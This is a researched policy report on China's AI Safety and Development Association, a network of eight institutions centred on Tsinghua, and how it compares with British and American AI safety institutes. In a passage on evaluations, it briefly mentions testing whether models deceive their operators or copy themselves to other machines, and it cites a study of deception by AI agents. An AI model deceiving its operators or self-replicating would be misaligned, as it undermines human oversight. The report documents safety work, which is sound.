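# China's AI Safety and Development Association: a network of institutions compared with single safety institutes

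## What AI safety institutes do and what China launched in 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its founders introduced it publicly in Paris in February 2025 as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up over the previous fifteen months. The British and American governments had each created one body with its own staff and budget, whereas China linked existing institutions, each of which kept its own identity and superiors.

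### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works on the risks of advanced AI. The definition is loose because these bodies vary a good deal. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of the Chinese network, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) include both institutes that deal mainly with present harms, such as biased software, and those that concentrate on catastrophe. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) used a narrower category made up of the British, American and Japanese institutes. These three are technical bodies inside government that have a mandate covering the safety of the most advanced systems and no regulatory powers.

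The British institute's job is to find out how AI models behave and to inform the people who decide how to regulate them and whether to release them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would not determine regulation, designate any system as safe or be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

AI safety institutes learn about models mostly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The British plan of 2023 set out four areas to evaluate: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, harms to society such as manipulation and discrimination, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. To test for misuse, an evaluator might check whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a chemical weapon. To test for loss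 of control, they might check whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines. In October 2026, the British AI minister confirmed that the British institute's scientists were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute gets such models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers.

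Institutes also do research, partly because tests alone cannot show everything that might go wrong. In June 2026 the British institute, AISI, published RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether an AI system discloses what it is when a user asks. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

Work on standards turns such methods into common practice. One group doing this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes institutes from ten jurisdictions and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability.

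The remaining function is working with foreign counterparts. Ministers gave the British institute the secretariat of what became the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who later took part in building CnAISDA, sat on the report's expert panel.

Araujo and colleagues collected three criticisms of the safety institute model: that the institutes specialise too narrowly and neglect matters such as innovation or bias, that they duplicate existing standards bodies, and that they are close enough to industry to cast doubt on their impartiality. The criticism about duplication is somewhat relevant to China, where several organisations were already doing this kind of work before the country had a national institute.

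### From Bletchley Park to a worldwide model

The idea of an AI safety institute came from Britain. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most advanced models. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier AI" being the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. As the summit closed, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, with the same chair and priority access to a new national supercomputer.

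The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced the American institute in the same week, coinciding with the commerce secretary's trip to the summit. The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In keeping with NIST's role, the institute was to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for outside researchers. The British institute had instead started from a team of researchers.

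The British government invited China to the Bletchley summit despite considerable controversy, and a Chinese vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics there. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

Other governments soon copied the idea. Japan founded an institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with comparable bodies in October 2024, including the European Union, whose AI Office also regulates the market. Singer and colleagues counted ten by February 2025. Canada, France and India departed from the British pattern by spreading the role across existing organisations. Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security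 Institute*.

The two founding institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British one is now the AI Security Institute.

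The institutes first met as a group in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members. China was not one of them, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the explanations for China's absence that were circulating at the time. Chinese officials may have moved slowly, the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited. DigiChina could not determine which was right, but judged that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

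### The launch in Paris

China gained a counterpart to the AI safety institutes (AISIs), at least in form, on 11 February 2025, when CnAISDA held its inaugural event as an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Its website was already online a few days earlier, in English only and with many dead links. The fullest account by the organisers is *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, another of the network's eight members. The Tsinghua institute put attendance at more than 60 experts from around the world. Its head, the policy scholar Xue Lan, chaired the meeting and introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AISI, which would represent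 the Chinese side in dialogue and cooperation with AISIs elsewhere.

Two other statements support the claim. The summit's official list of side events used the label "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua, made the same comparison in a *South China Morning Post* opinion article, adding that the network had government support. These statements come from the network's backers and an events programme, and none is a decision by a Chinese ministry. Five days before the launch, DigiChina saw no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office. Singer and colleagues, who had interviewed dozens of people by June 2025, found the claim of government support credible but could not establish what the relationship involved.

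Even the name was unsettled. The Chinese name means "China AI development and safety research network". In English, the website called it an association, while Fu called it a network. Development comes first in the Chinese name and safety first in the usual English one, which Singer and colleagues see as a possible sign that the founders stress safety to foreigners and development at home. The organisers' own English account of the launch weakens that reading a little, because it uses "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the last paragraph. Some of the variation may be unintentional.

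### One Chinese word for safety and security

A larger difficulty is that the Chinese word translated here as "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security". It appears in the ordinary Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. English tends to use "safety" for accidents and malfunctions and "security" for protection against enemies and criminals, although the distinction shifts. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" when it renamed its institute in February 2025 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). A Chinese translator could use *anquan* in both names.

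A translator therefore has to choose an English word for *anquan*, and the choice can change the apparent subject. DigiChina points out that the setting makes the meaning clear enough at an event for safety institutes, but in domestic rules the word often refers to something else. China's 2023 regulation on AI that produces text or images (generative AI) requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, and according to Singer and colleagues their main purpose is to prevent politically sensitive content. A foreign reader who takes "safety evaluation" in a Chinese text to mean a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may be reading about a censorship check.

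The word can also suggest the work of the security services. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift establishment of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. A safety institute could have used the same phrase, but his ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service, so foreign espionage and domestic stability are likely to weigh more in his idea of risk than in that of a computer scientist at Tsinghua.

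Chinese officials and scholars had their own tradition of thinking about AI and *anquan* before the international discussion took its present shape. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute and member of the network, published a framework for AI security in 2018. Balancing *anquan* with development is also a core message of Xi Jinping, China's leader, to officials. Any Chinese official would therefore recognise the formula "safety and development", though foreigners may find it an odd compromise in the name of a safety institute.

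The risks listed in a document are usually the best guide to what it means by *anquan*, which can be translated as "safety" or "security". The meaning is easy to tell in the launch document that CnAISDA shared in Paris, which mentions AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Its translators still wrote "safety" in most places and "security" in a passage on research networks. A Communist Party decision of July 2024 is much harder to interpret because it set the goal of an *anquan* supervision and regulation system for AI without stating which risks the system was to address.

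### The authorities around the network

Several bodies share authority over AI in China, and most of them have their own reasons to care about *anquan*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and online content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industries and two members of the network, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The Ministry of Science and Technology steers state research, and in 2021 it published ethical norms that call for AI to remain under human control at all times. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, had taken on a larger role in AI governance by 2025. Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might be the department that had supported CnAISDA, but they had no confirmation.

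The British and American institutes each belong to a government department, so the minister responsible for each is easy to identify. The American institute is part of the Department of Commerce. The British one moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026.

It is unclear what CnAISDA can do beyond what its members already do. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could not identify any separate staff, research teams or budget for the network, whereas they reported that the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. It is also unclear whom CnAISDA answers to, because its backers speak of government support without naming the department that gives it. Nor is it clear whether the network changes policy in China. Its founders include people with long-standing access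 to Chinese officials, and some of them have warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, but speaking for China in Paris does not by itself give them a say in the rules that the CAC or the MIIT writes for Chinese developers.

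## How the Chinese network is put together

In practice, CnAISDA acts through its eight members, since nobody has documented any resources that belong to the network alone. The public list of members has not changed since the launch. The network's website listed them in February 2025. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a July 2026 notice from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance about an event in Shanghai, names the same eight institutions as founders.

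### The eight members

Several of the eight were doing parts of a safety institute's job before the network existed. In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for Chinese counterparts to the British and American institutes and picked out five as the most promising in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024). CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory later joined the network directly, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance joined as part of its university. The fifth, a standards committee, did not join.

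*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, divides the association's members into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government-affiliated think tanks.

| Member | Type | Superior body or backing | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Ministry of Education | Policy research and international forums on AI governance; safety benchmarks |
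| Peking University | University | Ministry of Education | Research on AI alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend |
| Institute of Automation | Research institute | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's research on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| BAAI | Laboratory | Government-backed | Yearly conference with a forum on AI safety; involvement in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists |
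| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Laboratory | Government-backed | OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models; safety benchmarks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Laboratory | Government-backed | Contribution to a 2025 study of deception and harmful choices by AI agents |
| CAICT | Think tank | MIIT | Fangsheng, a platform for testing models; leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese companies |
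| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank | MIIT | Research and technical services for government; support for industry associations |

Calling the three laboratories "government-backed" does not identify which office can give them instructions, as naming a ministry would. The network's members clearly do not all answer to the same superior, however. No AI company belongs to the network, although BAAI itself develops advanced AI.

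### The puzzle of CCID

Singer and colleagues called CCID the most surprising participant. Its main business is industrial development. It describes itself as the lead coordinator for more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and one of its arms offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn inventions with both military and civilian uses into products. CCID had taken part in unofficial international dialogues on the digital economy, but it had a small role in AI policy compared with the other members.

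Singer and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that CCID might be there to provide coordination and support, as it seems to do for industry associations. Such a member would be useful to a network without its own office. But the visible coordination happens at Tsinghua, where the network has its contact details and whose institutes helped run both the Paris launch and the Shanghai event of July 2026.

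Alternatively, CCID might represent the development side of Chinese AI and so balance the members who worry most about safety. The Institute for AI International Governance's account of the Paris launch gives this idea some support. One speaker, Hu Guodong, directed an industry ministry laboratory for AI applications and system evaluation. The organisers did not name his employer, but he was probably CCID's representative, because CCID attended and the other Chinese speakers came from Tsinghua and CAICT. He talked mainly about the uses of AI in farming, business, shopping and medicine, though in the discussion he also called for closer cooperation on security governance.

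Neither explanation is entirely satisfying. CAICT already leads an alliance of AI companies, so the network did not need CCID to hear from industry. If Hu did speak for CCID, the name of his laboratory suggests that CCID has some experience testing AI systems, which could be a simpler reason to include it. CnAISDA has not published its reasons for choosing any of its members.

### Tsinghua and the listed experts

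Tsinghua University does the most to hold the members together. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA's published address and telephone number were both at the university. Four of the six Chinese speakers at the Paris launch were Tsinghua professors. Three of the four co-hosts of the Shanghai event in July 2026 were Tsinghua institutes, and the fourth, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, is not a member of the network. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, opened the event, and two of the three keynote speakers were also from Tsinghua. The third was from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

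The network's website adds some names but little about who does what. DigiChina found ten experts on it in February 2025, none of them with a stated role, and no director. In October 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), an article by the authors of the Carnegie study, described the people on the site as the network's leaders. The article names six people whom the site lists:

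- Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences.
- Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who also advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Xu Wei, the deputy director of Yao's institute.
- Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- Wei Kai of CAICT.
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

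Half of these six work at Tsinghua. The university's reach is wider still because Yao also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to Concordia AI, so two of the eight members have close ties to him. When the Institute for AI International Governance and the Qi Zhi Institute organised the Paris launch together, colleagues were cooperating as well as institutions in Beijing and Shanghai.

Fu Ying, the former vice minister who presented the network to English-speaking readers, was missing from its website when Singer and colleagues examined it, an omission they noted but did not explain. By October they were calling her the organisation's primary public spokesperson. She too belongs to Tsinghua, where she heads the Center for International Security and Strategy, one of the co-hosts in Shanghai. She thus had no published position in CnAISDA, at least in 2025, and foreign readers could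 not tell from the site whether her statements committed the other members.

### What analysts could not find

Throughout 2025 analysts found very little organisation behind these names. Five days before the launch, DigiChina could not tell whether CnAISDA would have a secretariat (a permanent office to run its affairs). Shortly after the summit, a commentator who had been in Paris wrote in Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter, that the network had no secretariat or executive body and was not "a concrete organization". In June Singer and colleagues suggested that Yao, Xue and Fu could form part of a secretariat if the network ever created one. Their October 2025 article reported that the network still had no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website.

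The last of these gaps, the lack of a Chinese-language site, is minor, but it suggests that the body deals mainly with foreigners. If it expected inquiries from Chinese developers or ministries, it would have good reason to publish in Chinese.

All these findings concern things that analysts did not find in interviews, published documents and a sparse website. Tsinghua could be lending the network a few people without announcing it. Somebody evidently organized the Shanghai event, which had more than 70 participants, including delegations from Britain, the United States and India. The evidence against a separate institution on the British scale is much stronger, because so large a staff would be hard to overlook.

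### Names and legal form

The Chinese name has kept the word for "network", *wangluo* (网络), while the English versions have varied. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have chosen "association" in English to avoid confusion with the similarly named International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The web address joins "cn" to "aisi", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, so the address itself suggests a comparison with other countries' institutes.

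The Chinese name is also older than the launch. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that described a network of the same name as roughly comparable to a safety institute. DigiChina found an earlier website, first archived that month, with the same Chinese name and a slightly different English one. The site named no people or organisations, and experts in Beijing were saying that autumn that China had not yet announced its counterpart to the safety institutes. The network may have grown out of Zeng's project, or its founders may have taken over a name already in use.

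A Chinese association (*xiehui*, 协会) is normally a registered body with a charter and officers, whereas "network" is not a legal category, so CnAISDA's Chinese name implies a looser arrangement than its English one. Neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues reported a charter or registration for CnAISDA. The notice of July 2026 kept "Association" in the title but described the body as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, which is closer to the Chinese name.

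### Who is not a member

The most notable institution missing from the network is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which the city's government established in September 2024. Singer and colleagues describe it as working like a safety institute for the municipality, and it appears to carry out safety evaluations of Chinese models. Its head, Zeng Yi, is one of the experts listed on the CnAISDA website, and his other employer, the Institute of Automation, is a member of the network.

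Beijing-AISI's local role is one possible reason. Beijing Normal University says the institute is based in the capital and serves it, but also shares its work with other provinces and aims to give China a stronger voice in AI governance. Those wider aims overlap with CnAISDA's purpose. Several groups had also been bidding to become China's national institute, and Zeng's was one of the visible candidates.

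Beijing-AISI is excluded from CnAISDA but still has ties to its members. It co-organises an AI safety programme for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation that Chinese internet bodies and companies helped to found. The World Internet Conference reported that Zeng, still the institute's dean, chaired a symposium of more than 50 experts in March 2026 to plan a report on the risks of frontier AI, the first in a planned annual series. Xue Lan attended as an adviser, and researchers from Peking University and CAICT contributed to the discussion. Staff of BAAI and CAICT also contributed to an earlier report from the programme, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. Foreign scientists can therefore meet many of the same Chinese experts through a programme with no formal connection to CnAISDA.

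The network also left out a similar body that Shanghai's government had set up in July 2024, possibly because it was doing little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, found no news of the Shanghai body's activity after its launch.

CnAISDA says it will promote safety standards, but it does not include TC260, the committee of China's national standards body that deals with cybersecurity, which had done the most relevant work on them. TC260 was the fifth promising counterpart in the IAPS study. It had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a technical standard for testing what generative AI produces. As a committee, it may not have suited a network of research institutions. CnAISDA's members have to take their proposals to TC260 from outside.

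### What kind of network it is

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008), a paper in organisation theory, offers a way to compare this arrangement with other networks. It covers groups of three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own goals. It distinguishes three forms of governance by whether one body acts as a broker for the whole network and, if so, whether that broker is a member.

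Under shared governance, the members make decisions together on a more or less equal footing, without a broker. In a network with a lead organisation, one member coordinates the main activities and decisions, and may also pay the administrative costs. In the third form, a separate administrative body exists only to run the network and provides no services of its own. It can range from a single coordinator to an office with a director, staff and board.

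Provan and Kenis argued that no form is best everywhere. Each tends to be effective under different conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for skills at network level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse and centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate, with members monitoring the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

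The number of members matters because relationships multiply faster than organisations. A network of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight members have 28 relationships to maintain if they all deal with each other, but only seven if the others deal only with one central member. Provan and Kenis thought shared governance would work best with fewer than six to eight organisations, although high trust could raise the limit. CnAISDA is at the upper edge of that range.

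Agreement on goals is harder to judge from outside. All eight members accepted a name that puts development and safety side by side, but that name is broad enough to suit both a ministry's think tank that promotes industry and a professor who warns of human extinction. Provan and Kenis expected a lead organisation to be useful where members are only partly committed to the network's goals, because it can keep the network focused on them when the members would not agree on them by themselves.

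The need for skills at network level depends on how much the members' tasks depend on each other and on what outsiders demand of the group. CnAISDA's members test models and write papers separately, which keeps the internal need low, but foreign governments and institutes want one Chinese counterpart to talk to, which raises the overall need. This suggests a moderate need, again closest to the conditions for a lead organisation. Trust among the members is largely undocumented beyond the personal ties around Yao and Tsinghua.

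The public evidence also suggests that Tsinghua is the network's lead organisation. Tsinghua's Xue Lan introduced CnAISDA in Paris, and institutes at the university have organised its events and published the news about them. Under shared governance, as Provan and Kenis describe it, no single entity represents the whole network. The shared address is not enough to establish a lead organisation, because they allow a few members to handle administration under shared governance too. A lead organisation in the full sense would also set the network's agenda and perhaps finance its administration, but no public document shows whether Tsinghua does either or needs the other seven members to agree. Provan and Kenis also describe intermediate cases, in which one organisation takes on some governing tasks and leaves others to the members, and CnAISDA may well be one of these.

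The theory has limits as a guide to a Chinese state-backed body. It predicts which form of network is likely to be effective under given conditions, so a good match is only indirect evidence of the form a network has. Many of its examples come from health and social services or business in the United States and Europe. *Modes of Network Governance* allows for networks created by government order, but CnAISDA's members may also cooperate or hold back because of their superiors in the state, for reasons unrelated to trust or size. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a review of about 15 years of studies citing the original article, concludes that researchers have widely adopted its vocabulary. The theory is therefore a reasonable tool for describing the Chinese network, which is a more modest use than predicting how well the network will work.

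If CnAISDA began to test models jointly, its members would have to agree on methods, share access and check one another's results, and they would need more common staff. Provan and Kenis would then expect a separate administrative body to work better than coordination by one university. No public sign of such a change had appeared by early December 2026, nor any report of a new member, a director or a different legal form. The July 2026 notice alone does not show whether institutions have joined or become inactive, because it lists founders rather than current members and introduces them with "including". The launch announcement's list was also open-ended, finishing with "etc."

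## Why China chose a coalition

No ministry or member of CnAISDA has publicly explained why China built a network instead of a single institute. Xue Lan came closest. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, he said at the Paris launch that the network was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a policy statement China issued in 2023, and that it gathered the country's strengths in AI development and safety. A single institute could also have implemented the initiative. Analysts have had to infer the reasons from the fifteen months before the launch, when several Chinese groups wanted to become the national institute and the leadership had not said whether there would be one.

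### From Bletchley to Paris

Some prominent Chinese scientists warned about extreme risks from AI before any safety institute existed. In May 2023 Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October others joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford that called for coordinated safety research and governance. In November the vice minister Wu Zhaohui led a Chinese delegation to the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain and the United States presented their new institutes. Singer and colleagues trace the ambition for a Chinese counterpart to that summit.

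Little happened in public for half a year. Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the statement in which other governments said they wanted a network of safety institutes. In June, at BAAI's annual conference, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably of a Chinese institute in reply to remarks by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk. That month, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network".

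Several more steps came within a week in July, around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. On 4 July Xue Lan and Andrew Yao appeared together at a Tsinghua forum on governing frontier AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a notice from Xue's institute, I-AIIG. The next day Zeng introduced his network at another forum, attended by many foreign researchers. The host, Concordia AI (2024), reports that the Shanghai official Zhuang Mudi committed the city in his opening remarks to a leading role in AI safety and governance, including testing large models. On 8 July the city government set up its own AI safety and governance laboratory.

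Yao also called publicly that month for a national institute, with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now heads an institute at Tsinghua. That account comes from *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article by Elmgren and Guest, who also co-wrote the Carnegie study.

The Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which sets domestic goals about once every five years, from 15 to 18 July. Its decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", in the official English translation, and listed this goal with cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. AI Frontiers recalled a year later that many observers had expected a national institute that would test frontier models. But the decision did not assign the work to anyone, and official commentary did little to define it. The party's explainer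 mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, called for research on the safety and controllability of general-purpose models.

More candidates emerged. On 3 September Beijing's government founded Beijing-AISI with Zeng as director. His deputy was Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI research institute, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Later that month, at the United Nations, Zeng showed his slide with the Chinese name that CnAISDA now uses. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The British institute visited Beijing-AISI in October.

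In November the existing institutes met in San Francisco without an official Chinese counterpart. Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua had followed the preparations closely. In a preview of the meeting, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), its researchers expected the participants to set a new direction for global AI governance. Elmgren and Guest anticipated the likely outcome in China that same week, about three months before the launch. They thought a Chinese institute would probably draw on existing bodies, either by "stitching together a consortium" or by using their staff and ideas.

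### Where the form came from

Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as following the approach of Canada, France and India, which had networks by February 2025. This doesn't fully explain where the idea came from, because Zeng had been speaking of a network since June 2024, and France and India announced their designs only in January 2025.

The foreign examples may still have made the design easier to defend. In the Chinese text of the document CnAISDA shared in Paris, the founders wrote that countries had set up "safety institutes, safety research networks" and other kinds of organisation. The Chinese phrase for "safety research network" also appears in CnAISDA's Chinese name. The English text has "institutions and associations" instead. A network launched a year earlier might have looked like a failure to create an institute, but by the Paris summit the founders could present it as one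 of several accepted forms.

China's industry alliances also offered a domestic model. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the state uses these alliances to coordinate companies, universities and local governments. It cites a count of 190 in Chinese AI by 2019, twice as many as in 2017. Typically a government sponsor founds the alliance, gives it money or other incentives and supervises its decisions. Some cities tie subsidies to membership. Hangzhou, for instance, requires companies to take part in its technology alliance before they can receive certain research funds.

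The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), for which CAICT provides the secretariat, is the most relevant case. The NDRC, the MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology led its founding in October 2017. Its formal description is "driven by the market and dominated by companies", and 511 of the 567 members on its list in March 2020 were companies. State-owned enterprises and government bodies nevertheless made up nearly half of its vice-chairs, compared with 9 percent of its ordinary members. Luong and Arnold conclude that the alliance probably follows the central government's priorities when they differ from the industry's.

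Chinese institutions working on AI safety were also forming networks in 2024. In July a group that included Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Shanghai district government launched the West Bund Dialogue, which they called a network for dialogue on AI safety and governance. The dialogue's founding appeal, *发起倡议* (2024), lists Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, three centres at Peking University, the research institutes of Alibaba and Tencent, and Huawei among the co-founders. Counting Zeng's project, CnAISDA was at least the third Chinese network on AI safety in about eight months.

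Coalitions were an ordinary form in China. If Chinese officials and scholars tend to set up networks whatever their aims, we can infer little about their aims from this one. The state's small contribution is more surprising. The AIIA had four named agencies behind it from the start, while CnAISDA had none. CnAISDA also has no companies among its members, which makes it look more like an academic consortium than an industry alliance.

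### Rival institutions

Singer and colleagues argue that the network saved the government from having to "pick winners" among institutions with competing claims, and they later called the coalition a piece of "political pragmatism" in AI Frontiers. In 2024, Elmgren and Guest described the Beijing and Shanghai bodies as competing for promotion to national level. They suspected similar manoeuvring inside the party-state over where an institute would sit, who would staff it and what its goals would be. Foreign institutes differed so much from one another that they offered no standard model for settling such disputes.

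The membership fits this account quite well. Neither municipal body joined, but institutions connected to each did. Zeng and Wei linked Beijing-AISI to two members, the Institute of Automation and CAICT. The Shanghai laboratory was a partnership between a municipal testing centre and the governance research centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was also a member. Both camps were therefore represented in the network, and neither could claim to have won.

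There was also a practical reason to combine institutions. Of the five counterparts that IAPS had thought most promising, it named only Shanghai AI Laboratory for more than one function of a safety institute. Any single institution would have needed to build up skills that the others already had. However, TC260, the strongest body on standards, was left out of the coalition, which counts against this explanation.

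Singer and colleagues mainly describe an effect of the design, which may not have been the motive. Tsinghua's leading role also complicates their argument, because a government intent on treating its institutions equally would be unlikely to let one university take the lead. Tsinghua may have been an acceptable host because it had not competed as openly as the two cities, but no source confirms this.

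The Chinese state does sometimes choose a single host. At the opening of WAIC in July 2025, it launched the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at one university, Fudan in Shanghai. According to *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026), the centre represented China a year later in developing a network of AI centres with United Nations support. This work, helping poorer countries to use AI, is less contentious than supervising frontier models, and there is no public sign that other universities wanted the job. Still, the case shows that representing China abroad on AI does not in itself require a coalition.

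A coalition can also help the state choose which companies to support, and Luong and Arnold found that the Chinese state used the AIIA this way. iDeepWise, the winner of the alliance's 2018 medical AI competition, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. CnAISDA has no known funds to distribute, but its members may still not stay equal.

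### The scholars who wanted an institute

In another account by Singer and colleagues, which gives their study its title, the initiative came from below. They call Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials take it up. The chronology supports this account. All the early public proposals came from academics, and the same few people appear at the July 2024 forums, in the international dialogues on AI risk and at the launch in Paris.

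These scholars seem to have wanted more than a network. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang helped to convene, met in Venice and issued a statement calling on states to develop domestic authorities able to detect and respond to catastrophic risks from AI. Participants and signatories came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others. A few days later, in *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, Zeng (2024) argued that China needed safety laboratories, research institutions and evaluation centres, as well as "a network for AI safety cooperation" that included government, industry and academia. In Paris, China got the network part of his plan, but without industry.

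This gap would make sense if the scholars built the kind of organization open to them. Professors cannot give themselves a government mandate or a line in the state budget, but they can persuade their universities and laboratories to appear under a common name. Yao, with his posts at Tsinghua and the Qi Zhi Institute, could have brought in two members by himself.

Personal ties do not explain the whole membership, however. CCID, an industry ministry think tank, had no visible link to the scholars' work on catastrophic risk and would be a strange choice for worried scientists acting alone. The scholars also belonged to more than one camp. Zeng had the name first, but Tsinghua became the centre of the network. Somebody must have reconciled his project with Tsinghua's, and there is no public record of who did. It could have been an official, in which case the state had a larger part in the design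 than the founders' biographies suggest.

### A seat abroad

Most analysts agree that the network's main job at the start was to represent China to foreign institutes. Geopolitechs reached this view within weeks of the launch, Singer and colleagues reached it after their interviews, and the founders said the same. Before the network existed, Elmgren and Guest had explained the practical need for an official counterpart. Without one, foreign institutes had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations had authority, and might spend their time on the wrong ones.

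China also had something to lose by staying away. According to the Geopolitechs commentator, members of the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network of institutes under the Biden administration as an effort to standardise model testing within the West and leave China out. Some Chinese experts worried that China would then feel compelled to build a rival system of standards. If the government shared these concerns, even a thinly staffed body to represent it would have been worth having.

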